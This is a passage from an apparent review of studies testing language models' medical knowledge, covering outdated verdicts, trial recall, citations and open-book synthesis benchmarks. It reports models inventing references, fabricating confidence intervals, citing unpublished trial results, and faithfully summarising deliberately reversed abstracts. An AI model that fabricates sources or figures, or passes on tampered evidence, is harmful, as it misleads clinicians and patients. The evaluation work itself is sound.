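That explanation is plausible, but the counts don't prove it. Vladika and colleagues did not report whether OLMo 2 answered better on reviews whose titles appeared more often, although its public training text would allow that comparison. An updated Cochrane review usually keeps its old title, so title counts often can't separate mentions of different versions, such as the 2011 and 2019 reviews on urinary infections. A different mix of verdicts in recent years could also lower the scores. Still, the citation figures and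 the title counts both fit that explanation.

### Conclusions that have changed

A model that remembers old reviews best may repeat conclusions that reviewers have since dropped. To test for this, Vladika and colleagues found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed for 512 of them, most often from "not enough information" to a firm answer. Two people, one of them a physician, checked every label in this smaller set, called MedChangeQA.

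The eight models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases, with OLMo 2 lowest and DeepSeek-V3 highest. Vladika and colleagues take this as a sign that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but picking one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time. Always answering "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time, because that was the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions. A cautious model that often gives this answer can therefore appear to rely on outdated knowledge even if it does not.

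The models' scores on the current verdicts are more worrying, because macro F1 ranged from 26 to 35 and random picks would score about 33. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, but the main result is that they matched both poorly.

Some of the models' explanations are better evidence of outdated memory. One question was about giving very premature babies probiotics to prevent necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. A 2014 Cochrane review strongly favoured this, but the 2023 update rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials. Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review by year. Even here the marking is open to argument, because the labelling instructions said that low certainty alone should not lead to "not enough information".

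A newer test better distinguishes outdated knowledge from ordinary mistakes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 721 questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. The options were the current recommendation, the superseded one, two that were never right, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1%, and the two that were never right 2.9% combined. If its mistakes had been random, it would have chosen those two, combined, twice as often as the superseded one. A former recommendation may sound more convincing than an invented one, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

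Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. Like Vladika and colleagues, they suspect that recent guidance appears less often in the training text. But when they asked what an older version of a guideline had recommended, naming the year, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as on the current version. Older versions have had more time to spread, so that explanation alone would predict higher accuracy on them. Perhaps developers give recent text more weight, or perhaps the year in the question has little effect on the models' answers.

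Giving a model the new guideline helps, but the model still doesn't always apply it fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) supplied old and new recommendations together. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. In Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, about 10% of answers still contained outdated content when the change concerned which patients were eligible, compared with 3% when the guideline had only added something new.

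### A second try with the abstract

Wang and Chen gave GPT-5 another attempt at 500 questions it had missed, this time with something to read:

| Text supplied | Missed questions now answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the review behind the question | 79% |
| Up to three abstracts from a PubMed search, excluding that review | 23% |
| A random abstract | 10% |

The random abstract shows how many missed questions a model answers correctly on a second try when the text can't help. So only about 13 of the 23 points for the PubMed search are likely due to what the search found.

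The jump to 79% suggests that GPT-5 mostly lacked the facts and could use them once it had them. But the task was easy, because the abstract already contained the conclusion. The tests MedEvidence and MedMeta, covered in a later section, are much harder because the model is given the separate trials and must draw the conclusion itself.

Wang and Chen also project from the 500 missed questions that GPT-5's accuracy over all the questions would be 93.2% with the right abstract and 75.2% with the PubMed search. This assumes that GPT-5 would still get every other question right when given the extra text, but a misleading abstract could easily lead it to change a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini reached 91.6% with the right abstract. Its error rate of about 8% is close to the share of labels that failed Wang and Chen's own check, so there may be little left to gain on this test.

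### Answers in free text

One way round the problem of labels is to let the model write a paragraph. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, did this with 268 Cochrane reviews. Software split each model's paragraph, and the reviewers' own conclusion, into single facts, and another model compared them. Recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that appear in the answer. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that the review supports, with a deduction for contradictions:

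precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted)

All 268 reviews were published after January 2025, the training cutoff of the most recent main model. A model answering from memory might draw on an earlier version of a review, or on the trials in it, but could not have memorised the review itself. The test therefore partly measures how well a model synthesises the evidence it remembers.

Without search tools, GPT-5.1 had the highest F1, at 0.33 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.29 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.24. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developers have not said when its training text ends, scored 0.32. The reviewers' own conclusions, entered as if a model had written them, scored 0.95.

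These scores understate the quality of the answers, because a true statement that the review doesn't mention lowers precision just as an invented one does. GPT-5.1 wrote about 47 facts per answer, while the reviewers' conclusions contained 10 to 11. The marking is also uncertain, since two doctors who judged whether reviews supported the models' facts agreed only 69% of the time. Recall is easier to interpret. GPT-5.1 left out 62% of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions, even though it wrote far more than the reviewers did.

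When Jung and colleagues blocked access to the review, searching the web did not improve GPT-5.1's score, which was 0.30, slightly below its score from memory. Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 with search and the same kind of block, though on a more recent set of reviews. Most of the other results in this section come from models that are now several generations old, so current ones should score higher. The pattern in those results may persist even as scores rise, because a better model's training data will still cover some findings far more often than others.

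### Where memory does better

GPT-4o-mini did no better on Cochrane reviews than always answering "yes", but it did very well on guidelines from the American Heart Association. Wang and Chen showed it 2,581 recommendations and asked whether evidence supported each one, and it was right 94.0% of the time. Understandably, it made 101 mistakes on recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion and only 3 on those with the best evidence.

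This is encouraging, but the question was easy. The prompt included the recommendation, and an expert panel seldom publishes a recommendation that nothing supports. The Association also uses set phrases for different strengths, such as "is reasonable" for a moderate recommendation, so a model can rank recommendations by their wording alone.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the evidence are harder to explain by wording alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, it correctly rated recommendations with the best trial evidence slightly higher (about 4.1 to 4.2) than those based on limited data or opinion (3.6 to 3.8).

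The model did much worse on questions drawn from guidelines in ordinary prose, scoring 56.3% overall and just 31.6% when the right answer was "no". In one case it answered that dry needling, a treatment with thin needles, adds to the benefit of physiotherapy for chronic neck pain, but the guideline had found no added benefit.

A model's memory may also be useful to statisticians. The shrinkage estimate in the previous section needed a starting guess, known as a prior, about how much age changes a drug's effect. Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, asked models to supply priors for a different quantity, the number of adverse events that patients in a trial suffer. Their data came from the control group of one trial in advanced prostate cancer, with 468 patients at 125 sites. The statistical model has three layers:

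- events for a patient at site j ~ Poisson(λⱼ)
- λⱼ, the average number of events per patient at that site ~ Gamma(α, β)
- α ~ Exponential(a) and β ~ Exponential(b)

The language model chose a and b. Arai and colleagues compared its choices with values from an earlier meta-analytic study, which set both to 0.1. They tested how well each version predicted events at sites left out of the calculation, using a score on which numbers closer to zero are better.

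Llama 3.3 had the best result, −3.84, compared with −3.96 for the meta-analytic prior. Arai and colleagues write that all the models' priors beat the meta-analytic one, but their own results contradict this. Of the 12 combinations they tried of model, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are), five did better than the meta-analytic prior, one did the same and six did worse. Picking the best of 12 after seeing the scores is risky for the same reason as picking star signs in the aspirin trial.

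Arai and colleagues also estimate that with Llama's prior the trial could need 66 fewer patients, because that prior predicted slightly better with 80% of the data than the meta-analytic prior did with all of it. The scores were −4.093 and −4.103, but this difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the typical variation of about 0.1 between repeated runs. They report the meta-analytic prior's score only with all the data, so that prior might have done just as well with 80%. These results suggest that a model can supply a usable prior from memory, about as good as one from a meta-analysis in this single trial.

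Half of the prompts stated that the patients had advanced prostate cancer, and the other half mentioned no disease. Naming the disease improved the predictions in only two of six comparisons. Arai and colleagues infer that general knowledge of clinical trials is enough for this task. Alternatively, the models may have learned little about these patients that they could turn into numbers.

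## Tests of memory for single studies and particular populations

For a patient like the 84-year-old with kidney disease, a model often needs to recall single studies as well as the conclusions of reviews. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that asks the same models both what a review found across all its patients and what a single study found about one kind of patient.

### Why scores from separate tests can't be compared

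Similar scores on separate tests don't mean that models remember single trials about as well as reviews. GPT-5 correctly answered 67.8% of the questions about Cochrane reviews in the test by Wang and Chen. In another test, described below, GPT-5.2 judged whether cancer trials had succeeded from only an identification code, and was right 67% of the time. The first test had three possible answers and the second had two, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 60.6% and 58.4% respectively. The trials also came from leading journals, so they were probably better known than many of the reviews, and models do better on much-cited work.

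Avnat and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, show that scores depend heavily on the choice of test. GPT-4 scored 56.7% on their own numerical questions, but other researchers reported 80.0% on Japan's national medical exam. A third group found scores from 17% to 75% on board exams, depending on the specialty.

A fair comparison would pair each meta-analysis with one of its trials and ask about both in the same words. "It works" would have to be the correct answer equally often for meta-analyses and trials, and the researchers would need to report results separately for famous and obscure papers. A third set of questions could cover subgroups within the same trials.

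The nearest existing work, *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026), tests what models know about a drug's indications (the diseases it treats) and contraindications (the conditions in which a patient should not take it). Contraindications often concern a particular group, such as people with kidney failure. The researchers turned 1,800 facts of both kinds into closed-book questions for five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models. Each question lists the true disease and four random ones, so guessing scores 20% on both kinds. This removes two of the problems above, the answer format and the base rate.

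The researchers also counted how often indications and contraindications appear in text. Of those they checked, 26.3% of the indications appear in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, but only 11.4% of the contraindications do. On Wikipedia the figures are 20.3% and 9.8%. If models remember best what their training text repeats, they should recall more about whom a drug helps than about whom it harms.

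### Guessing a trial's result from its title

Windisch and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested language models' memory of particular trials by removing the evidence in steps. They used 250 randomised cancer trials published in seven leading journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial compared two groups and had a single primary endpoint, the main outcome by which the investigators judge success. Of these trials, 146 met their endpoint (positive) and 104 did not (negative). Three models, without search tools, had to label each trial positive or negative.

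| Text supplied | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract, with the result reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same reversed text, plus the real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

In the last two rows, an answer is correct if it follows the reversed result.

A DOI is the code that permanently identifies an article online, and it contains nothing about the trial's result. Always answering "positive" would score 58.4%, which is within the 95% intervals for Gemini and Claude (57% to 69%). Averaging accuracy on positive trials with accuracy on negative ones gives each model a score between 63% and 66%, while guessing or always answering "positive" would score 50%. All three models are at least four standard errors above 50%, so their answers carried some information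 about the results.

That information need not come from memory of the trial, since a DOI often reveals the publisher, journal and year, and some journals may publish more positive trials than others. Windisch and colleagues suggest checking this by swapping DOIs between trials or making up DOIs with the same prefix and year, but they did neither.

Titles gave the models much more information. Some titles state the result, but the researchers had to edit only 13 of the 250 to reverse it. A model that took the result from those 13 and answered "positive" for all the rest would score about 61%. Most of the accuracy above that must come from subtler clues in the titles or from what the models had learned in training. Even in the second case, a model may not be recalling the trial itself. The title names the drug and the disease, so a model that has learned that the drug later became standard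 treatment can infer that its trial succeeded.

The models nearly always followed the reversed abstracts, which is reassuring for open-book use. Adding the real DOI lowered the scores of Gemini and Claude by about one point, or two or three trials out of 250. Windisch and colleagues conclude that identifiers can occasionally compete with the text. They may be right, but a change this small could easily be chance, especially as the models' answers can vary from run to run. The reversed abstracts also stated their results very plainly, and a model might rely more on memory if an abstract were vague or incomplete.

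*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) reports a more specific sign of memory. Researchers asked a model for the recorded outcomes of 286 items from a life-science benchmark, each with a history of clinical development, without supplying any evidence about them. The model could answer "unknown", and 84% of its 238 definite answers were right. The researchers also asked how many development programmes the source data listed for each item, and the recalled numbers tended to rise with the true ones (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match in order). Someone with only general knowledge would struggle to produce such counts, although they might guess that a well-known item has more programmes than an obscure one. The model reported recognising 73% of the benchmark items but only 6% of items absent from the data, so it was not simply reporting that it recognised every item.

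### Knowing a trial but not its subgroups

A trial's result on its primary endpoint is an average over everyone in the trial, but an early test of language models also included a question about a subgroup. Huang, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking ChatGPT-4 on a radiation oncology in-training exam*, gave two versions of ChatGPT an American exam for trainee radiation oncologists. ChatGPT-3.5 got 63.1% of all the questions right and ChatGPT-4 got 74.1%, but on questions based on particular trials or studies they scored only 30.8% and 53.9%. Those percentages fit 4 and 7 right answers out of 13, or 8 and 14 out of 26. With so few questions, the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

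In one question, Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 which histology (the type of tumour under the microscope) gained most from chemotherapy in PORTEC-3, a trial that added chemotherapy to radiotherapy for women with high-risk cancer of the womb lining. The right answer was serous tumours, but ChatGPT-3.5 chose endometrioid and ChatGPT-4 chose carcinosarcoma. When asked whether they knew the trial, both models said they were familiar with it and gave a short summary. Both then chose the right answer once they had the abstract.

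This is consistent with the models having learned the outline of the trial but not the subgroup result. Asking a model whether it knows a trial is therefore a poor check, because it can summarise the trial well and still give a wrong answer about the patients in question. But the evidence here is a single four-option question put to models from 2023. The exam also treats the difference between tumour types as settled, whereas a reader using a checklist like ICEMAN would first check whether the investigators had predicted it.

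Newer models do much better on exams in this field. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* reports that Qwen correctly answered 85.3% of 346 recall questions in a Chinese radiation oncology exam. The questions covered facts, doses and guideline clauses, so the score can't show how much memory for trials has improved. Repeating the PORTEC-3 question today wouldn't show this either. The exam that included it and the paper about that exam have been online for years, so the answer may well be in a newer model's training text, a problem known as contamination.

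### Listing the trials from memory

A harder task is to recall all the trials on a question and combine them. *LLM Task Prompts*, a supplement to a preprint, documents an experiment of this kind with Claude Sonnet 5. The experiment concerns STEMI, a type of heart attack in which one artery is blocked and others are often narrowed. Cardiologists can open only the blocked artery, known as the culprit, or treat the narrowed ones as well. A 2020 meta-analysis by Feistritzer and colleagues pooled the trials comparing these approaches.

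The model is prompted to carry out the same review independently. It must list the trials with their authors, journals, sizes and outcomes, calculate a pooled effect, write a conclusion and flag anything uncertain. In three runs the model relied on memory, and in five it could search. The supplement gives the prompts but not the results. The design is still instructive because several things make such results hard to interpret.

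The memory and search runs had different literature cutoffs, the dates after which the model must ignore all publications. The cutoff was 31 December 2019 in the memory runs and 25 July 2019 in the search runs. The original reviewers finished searching on the July date, but they made an exception for COMPLETE, a trial published later. A model that obeyed the July cutoff would have to omit COMPLETE, which would count as a missed trial when its list was compared with the published review. The December cutoff allowed COMPLETE. Any difference between the memory and search runs on this trial could therefore come from the instructions.

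A model also can't set aside all the information in its training text from after a certain date. It can omit a trial that it dates to 2021, but its overall assessment of which treatment works better draws on all its training text, including later guidelines. Under the prompt, the model must exclude any study it can't date with confidence, so a short list may reflect these exclusions as well as failures of recall.

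One could check whether a model remembered a correct pooled effect rather than calculated it by recalculating the effect from the trial results the model listed. If the model's answer matched the published figure but not the recalculated one, the model probably recalled the published meta-analysis.

The supplement describes a second, more direct test. It gave the model the references of nine trials that added metformin, a diabetes drug, to cancer treatment, and asked for each trial's results. In five of the eight runs, the model also had to state whether each number came from the original article, from a table in another meta-analysis or from unverified recall, but a model has no reliable way to know this. Each experiment covers only one clinical question, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well the model recalls trials on other questions.

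### Directions that common sense can supply

People who inject drugs are hard for researchers to study. In *Large Language Model-Generated Behavioral Patterns for Epidemiological Modeling*, Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026) collected 28 associations about this group whose direction is clear from published research. One is that homeless people who inject drugs are more likely to overdose than those with stable housing. When asked directly for the direction of each association, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the literature on 26, DeepSeek v3.2 on 25 and GPT-OSS-120B on 23.

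Common sense is enough to match these scores. In the published list, 18 of the 28 associations are positive, so always answering "more" would score 64%. A better rule is that risky things go together, and that less risk goes with being in treatment or with smoking or snorting drugs instead of injecting them. This rule gets 26 right, the same as Claude. One of its two misses is the finding, in the studies cited, that people with more injecting partners were less likely to use someone else's syringe. The direct questions therefore can't show whether the models remember any of the studies.

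The list also shows which associations come from meta-analyses and which from single studies, so in principle it could be used to compare the models' accuracy on the two, which nobody has done. But each model made only two to five mistakes, far too few for that comparison.

Older models relied on general expectations far more crudely. In *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) had small models fill in the blank in sentences such as "Hepatitis has symptoms such as …". The best model's first five guesses included a right answer only 18.5% of the time. It repeatedly guessed "headache" or "pain" for rare conditions, and its guesses depended heavily on the wording of the sentence, whatever the disease.

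A better test needs findings that nobody could guess. Patel, Manrai and colleagues come closer in *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*. They calculated 115,056 correlations between exposures, such as chemicals and foods, and health measures in 80,000 American adults, then had an OpenAI model from August 2024 predict 1,500 of them. The model rated the evidence as high for only 23 pairs, and its predicted direction agreed with the survey for 73% of those. For the 1,233 pairs it rated as borderline, agreement was 12%. Random guesses would agree about half the time, so the model presumably often predicted no direction. Either way, its predictions were of little use outside the best-known associations.

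Mao and colleagues also tested whether the models' descriptions of individuals reflected their knowledge. They presented each of 224 profiles of people who inject drugs twice, once with stable housing and once as homeless. The models generated each person's behaviour over four weeks, such as how often they injected. Claude's output matched the published direction for 18 of the 28 associations, DeepSeek's for 13 and GPT-OSS's for 19.

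Claude and DeepSeek lost most of their points because, for some behaviours, they gave all 224 people the same value, which left no association to measure. Where there was an association, Claude got 18 of 22 right and DeepSeek 13 of 17. GPT-OSS varied its answers more, but they were unstable. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the effect of homelessness kept the same direction in only 57% of comparisons. These models often failed to apply to a person what they correctly stated about the group. That is relevant to doctors, whose questions are usually about one person, although generating behaviour for a simulation is quite different from advising a patient.

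### Recalling numbers

Knowing the direction of an effect is often not enough to weigh benefits against harms. When Mao and colleagues asked about homelessness, Claude volunteered some odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. They can be set beside published estimates from the same paper:

| Outcome in homeless people who inject drugs | Claude's odds ratio (95% interval) | Published odds ratio (95% interval) |
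|---|---|---|
| Injecting in public | 2.87 (2.09 to 3.94) | 4.23 (3.17 to 5.65) |
| Injecting more often | 1.57 (1.12 to 2.20) | 1.40 (1.08 to 1.82) |
| Using someone else's syringe | 1.72 (1.23 to 2.40) | 1.93 (1.67 to 2.23) |
| Non-fatal overdose | 1.59 (1.10 to 2.30) | 1.64 (1.49 to 1.81) |

Three of Claude's four estimates are about the right size. The estimate for injecting in public is much too low, although Claude described its estimates as adjusted for other traits, which may explain part of the gap. None of the four matches any estimate the paper lists for the same outcome. Claude's intervals probably don't come from real data, and they make a reasonable guess look like a research finding.

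A test outside medicine found even less memory for exact results. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling only 14 of 180 papers. The researchers asked for the main effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. None of the recalled values came within 0.20 of the published one, a margin wide enough that giving a typical effect size every time would probably have produced one or two matches.

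Avnat and colleagues ran the largest test of memory for medical numbers, putting 24,542 questions to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old. The questions come from a database of findings from more than 50,000 publications. Kahun, which makes a diagnostic tool, owns the database, funded the study and employs 11 of its 15 authors. The company therefore had a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are weak at this task, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

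A typical numerical question asks what share of people with a certain disease have a certain symptom, and offers three ranges and "I do not know". The other questions, which the researchers call semantic, ask for the most common symptoms or other features of a disease. Leaving out the "I do not know" answers, the results were:

| | Numerical accuracy | Numerical questions answered | Semantic accuracy | Semantic questions answered |
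|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.7% | 96.4% | 68.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.3% | 63.7% | 68.7% | 94.6% |

Avnat and colleagues conclude that the models were better at semantic questions than at numerical ones. That may be true, but a numerical question has one right answer and a semantic question can have up to five, so guessing would not earn the same score on both. Comparing the models with people on numerical questions alone avoids this problem. On 100 of these questions, two doctors and four medical students averaged 82.3%, compared with 64.3% for Claude and 55.8% for GPT-4. Always choosing the most common range would have scored 47%.

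Claude declined to answer 36% of the numerical questions, and its abstentions were more useful than the paper suggests. The researchers found no significant link between how often a model answered questions about a topic and how accurate it was on that topic, so they warn against treating abstention as a guide to reliability. But GPT-4 got 59.5% right on the questions that both models answered and only 51.5% on those that it attempted and Claude declined, so Claude tended to abstain on harder questions.

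### Invented citations

A model that can't recall a study can still produce a plausible reference. In the test by Patel and colleagues, 615 of the model's 1,500 references (41%) were unverifiable. This rate is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers asked about many weak associations that may have no literature, and newer models may invent fewer references. The unverifiable references may also include real papers cited with the wrong title or year, which would mislead a reader less than papers that don't exist.

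Frequent citations don't show that a model recalls the literature well. Vladika and colleagues counted terms such as "meta-analysis" and "journal" in eight models' answers about Cochrane reviews. GPT-4o referred to specific studies least and often wrote only that "many studies" had shown something. The two biomedical models, BioMistral and PMC-LLaMA, tended to refer to specific studies most, although PMC-LLaMA had the lowest score of the eight.

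*LLM Task Prompts* recommends looking up every reference by title, author and year in a database such as PubMed. This catches papers that don't exist, but not false claims about real ones. In the exam that Huang and colleagues describe, ChatGPT-3.5 cited results from a breast cancer trial, NSABP B-51, to support a correct answer. A search would have found the trial, but its investigators had not yet published any results.

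## Experiments that give the model the studies

Open-book tests show how well a model weighs evidence without having to recall it. In the first two tests below, the model gets the separate trials and must reach the conclusion itself, whereas Wang and Chen supplied the abstract of the finished review.

### Matching the reviewers' conclusions

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test built from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks about one finding from a review, such as whether fatigue is higher, lower or the same on a drug compared with a placebo. The model gets the trials behind that finding, as full text where the licence allows it and otherwise as abstracts, but not the review itself. It must choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" (the reviewers analysed the data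 but could not draw a firm conclusion) or "insufficient data" (no study had enough data to analyse).

DeepSeek V3 scored highest of the 24 models, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. The final version of the paper (2026) covers 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and DeepSeek V3 still scores highest. Polzak and colleagues originally described 284 questions, but the scores fit 250, because 62.4% is exactly 156 out of 250 and no whole number out of 284 rounds to 62.4%.

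Five of the models also answered the questions from memory:

| Model | From memory | With the studies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (R1-Distill) | 39.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42.8% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.8% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 11.6% | 36.8% |

Giving models the studies raised their accuracy by 14 to 30 points, so missing facts explain many of the mistakes they make from memory. But even with the studies, the best model got 38% of the questions wrong.

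Three clinicians also answered 20 of the questions using the same material, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 72% correct. With so few questions, their lead over DeepSeek V3 could easily be due to chance. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, are not sceptical enough of weak findings. They may be right, but the experts in this comparison wrote the reviews, and had far more time and information than the models or the three clinicians.

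### One question worked through

One MedEvidence question is about cholinesterase inhibitors, a type of drug for memory problems, in people with multiple sclerosis. The model has to judge whether doctors' ratings of the change in patients' thinking are higher on the drug than on placebo. It gets two trials of one such drug, donepezil. The first found a significant improvement (p = 0.036). The second, larger trial found a nonsignificant trend in the same direction (p = 0.097).

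DeepSeek R1 described these results as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". In fact both trials favour the drug. A quick way to combine them is to convert each p-value to a z-score (how many standard errors the result is from no effect), add the two and divide by √2:

z = (2.10 + 1.66) / √2 ≈ 2.66

The combined p-value is about 0.008, which is stronger evidence than either trial provides alone. This calculation weights the trials equally, but giving the larger one more weight makes little difference. The Cochrane reviewers' full meta-analysis also found a significant benefit, so the right answer was "higher". Of 24 models, 13 gave that answer.

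Another question compares restricting fluids during surgery with adjusting them to measurements of the patient's circulation. GPT-4.1 received five trials. In one, 15% of patients on restricted fluids had major complications, compared with 5% on adjusted fluids (p = 0.27). In another, the figures were 8% and 2% (p = 0.36). Two more found no significant difference, and the fifth didn't test restricted fluids.

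GPT-4.1 answered "no difference" because none of the relevant results was statistically significant. But the complication rate was three or four times as high with one method as with the other, which suggests that the trials were too small to show whether the two are equally safe. The reviewers judged the effect uncertain, citing weaknesses in the studies, imprecision and indirectness. Only one of the 24 models gave the same answer.

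Both models used each p-value to decide whether there was an effect and then compared those conclusions, as careless readers do with subgroups. Combining the estimates would have helped in both cases. A current model that can write and run code could do this, but MedEvidence only tested whether models could answer from the text.

### Weak evidence and long inputs

The models matched the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. They did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", an answer they seldom chose. These findings overlap, since reviewers mostly call an effect uncertain when the evidence is poor. The models are therefore likely to be less reliable for patients whom trials leave out, because the evidence about them tends to be less certain.

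In one case, a study of 12 people with Parkinson's disease reported less fatigue on the drug doxepin (p = 0.02), and DeepSeek R1 answered "lower". The reviewers had considered the study too small for a conclusion, so the answer scored as correct was "insufficient data", which no model chose. DeepSeek R1 gave the study too much weight, but the best answer may be "possibly lower, from one tiny study", which wasn't an option.

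Some questions were unfair, such as one that asked whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease. The study's abstract reported a significant improvement on the drug and a non-significant one on placebo, but gave no figures for the placebo group. The reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference. A careful reader could have noticed that the abstract lacked this comparison, but could not have made it. Every model got this question and 52 others wrong.

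Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did. Part of this gap comes from how they measured agreement, which was to have DeepSeek V3 answer the question from each study alone. If it misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing, and the model was then likely to get the whole question wrong too. Two clinicians who repeated this step on a sample agreed with the model's ratings 74% of the time.

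Instructing the models to weigh the evidence did not reliably improve their performance. In a second version of the test, the prompt told the model to act as a Cochrane author and to note each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

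Longer inputs also reduced accuracy, except in models with more than 100 billion weights. On average, models got 50% of questions right when all the studies were given as abstracts and 30% when all were given as full papers. These were different questions, so length may not be the only reason. When Polzak and colleagues replaced full papers with abstracts on the same questions, most of the weakest models improved, while the best models usually did slightly worse. A strong model should therefore get the full paper, which is also more likely to list the groups the trial excluded.

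No one has repeated MedEvidence with the models of late 2026, which should do better. But some of the weakness may remain, since even GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to apply guideline changes fully in Zeng and colleagues' test.

### What each kind of input adds

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025, instead of choosing a label. Three other models scored each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published conclusion. A 5 means the two are equivalent, a 3 means the main finding is right but details are missing, and a 0 means the two contradict each other.

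| What the model had to work with | Gemini Flash 2.5 | o4-mini | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Title only, with structured reasoning | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.77 |
| Abstracts of all the studies | 3.16 | 2.79 | 2.58 |
| Search results, ten abstracts per query | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.31 |
| Abstracts of all the studies, with findings reversed | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the model splits the topic into smaller questions, answers them from memory, drafts a conclusion and revises it if a check finds gaps. Gemini's score rises by 0.80 without any new information, so a plain question doesn't bring out everything the model remembers. But some of the gain may come from presentation. Unlike the title-only prompt, the structured prompt includes instructions to give effect sizes and caveats, which earn marks.

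The next gap, from 2.90 to 3.16, measures how much giving the models the studies improves on recall alone. The gain is small for Gemini and smaller for o4-mini, but 0.81 for Gemma. The stronger models probably recall more of the literature, perhaps including the meta-analyses in the test. Testing each model on meta-analyses published after its training cutoff would help show how much of its performance is recall.

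Replacing the complete set of abstracts with search results made almost no difference to Gemini's result (3.16 and 3.17), but Gemma's was 0.27 worse. The search covered 25,000 abstracts, of which 2,250 belonged to the 81 meta-analyses and the rest were selected at random from PubMed. Most of the random abstracts would be easy to ignore. Few would describe trials of the right drug in the wrong patients, which are much harder to recognize as irrelevant.

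Even when the models were given every abstract, the best score was only slightly above 3. They usually got the main finding but missed details, which may include the patients it applies to.

The comparisons between models are less reliable than those between inputs. Ha and colleagues used Gemini Flash 2.5 to filter the test set, keeping only meta-analyses whose conclusions it rated as possible to infer from the abstracts. They also used o4-mini as one of the three judges, so it scored its own answers. The judges' average scores were close to those of human markers, but on a single answer the judges and humans could differ by well over a point.

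Ha and colleagues also compared Gemma with MedGemma, a version with extra medical training. MedGemma scored 0.40 higher from memory but only 0.14 higher when given the abstracts, a difference that could be due to chance. In MedEvidence, medical versions of general models did no better than the originals and often did worse. Extra medical training therefore seems to help models recall facts more than it helps them weigh evidence.

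### Is the test with reversed findings fair?

For the last row of the table, a model rewrote the evidence to reverse its findings. Given this evidence, every model wrote a false conclusion. Ha and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability and describe the models as "obedient synthesizers rather than critical reasoners".

The prompt told the models to base the conclusion strictly on the text supplied, to add no outside knowledge and not to comment on whether the text was complete, so a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed the test. The reversed findings were also hard to recognise as false, because the instructions for writing them asked for medically plausible results.

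Windisch and colleagues, whose experiment is described in the previous section, also reversed the results of cancer trials, but they counted a model as correct when it followed the text. Doctors usually need a model to do this, because if a new trial overturns an old belief, a model that answers from memory instead of the abstract will give outdated advice.

A fairer test would allow the model to report a conflict. It could reverse one abstract out of eleven and include real cases in which new evidence overturned old. The best response would state what the supplied studies found and add that this contradicts earlier research. The experiment still shows that a model given the usual instructions to stick to its sources offers no protection against bad sources.

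It also shows that BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, is useless for this purpose. Gemini scored 0.855 for conclusions based on the real abstracts and 0.845 for those based on the reversed ones.

### When retrieval distracts

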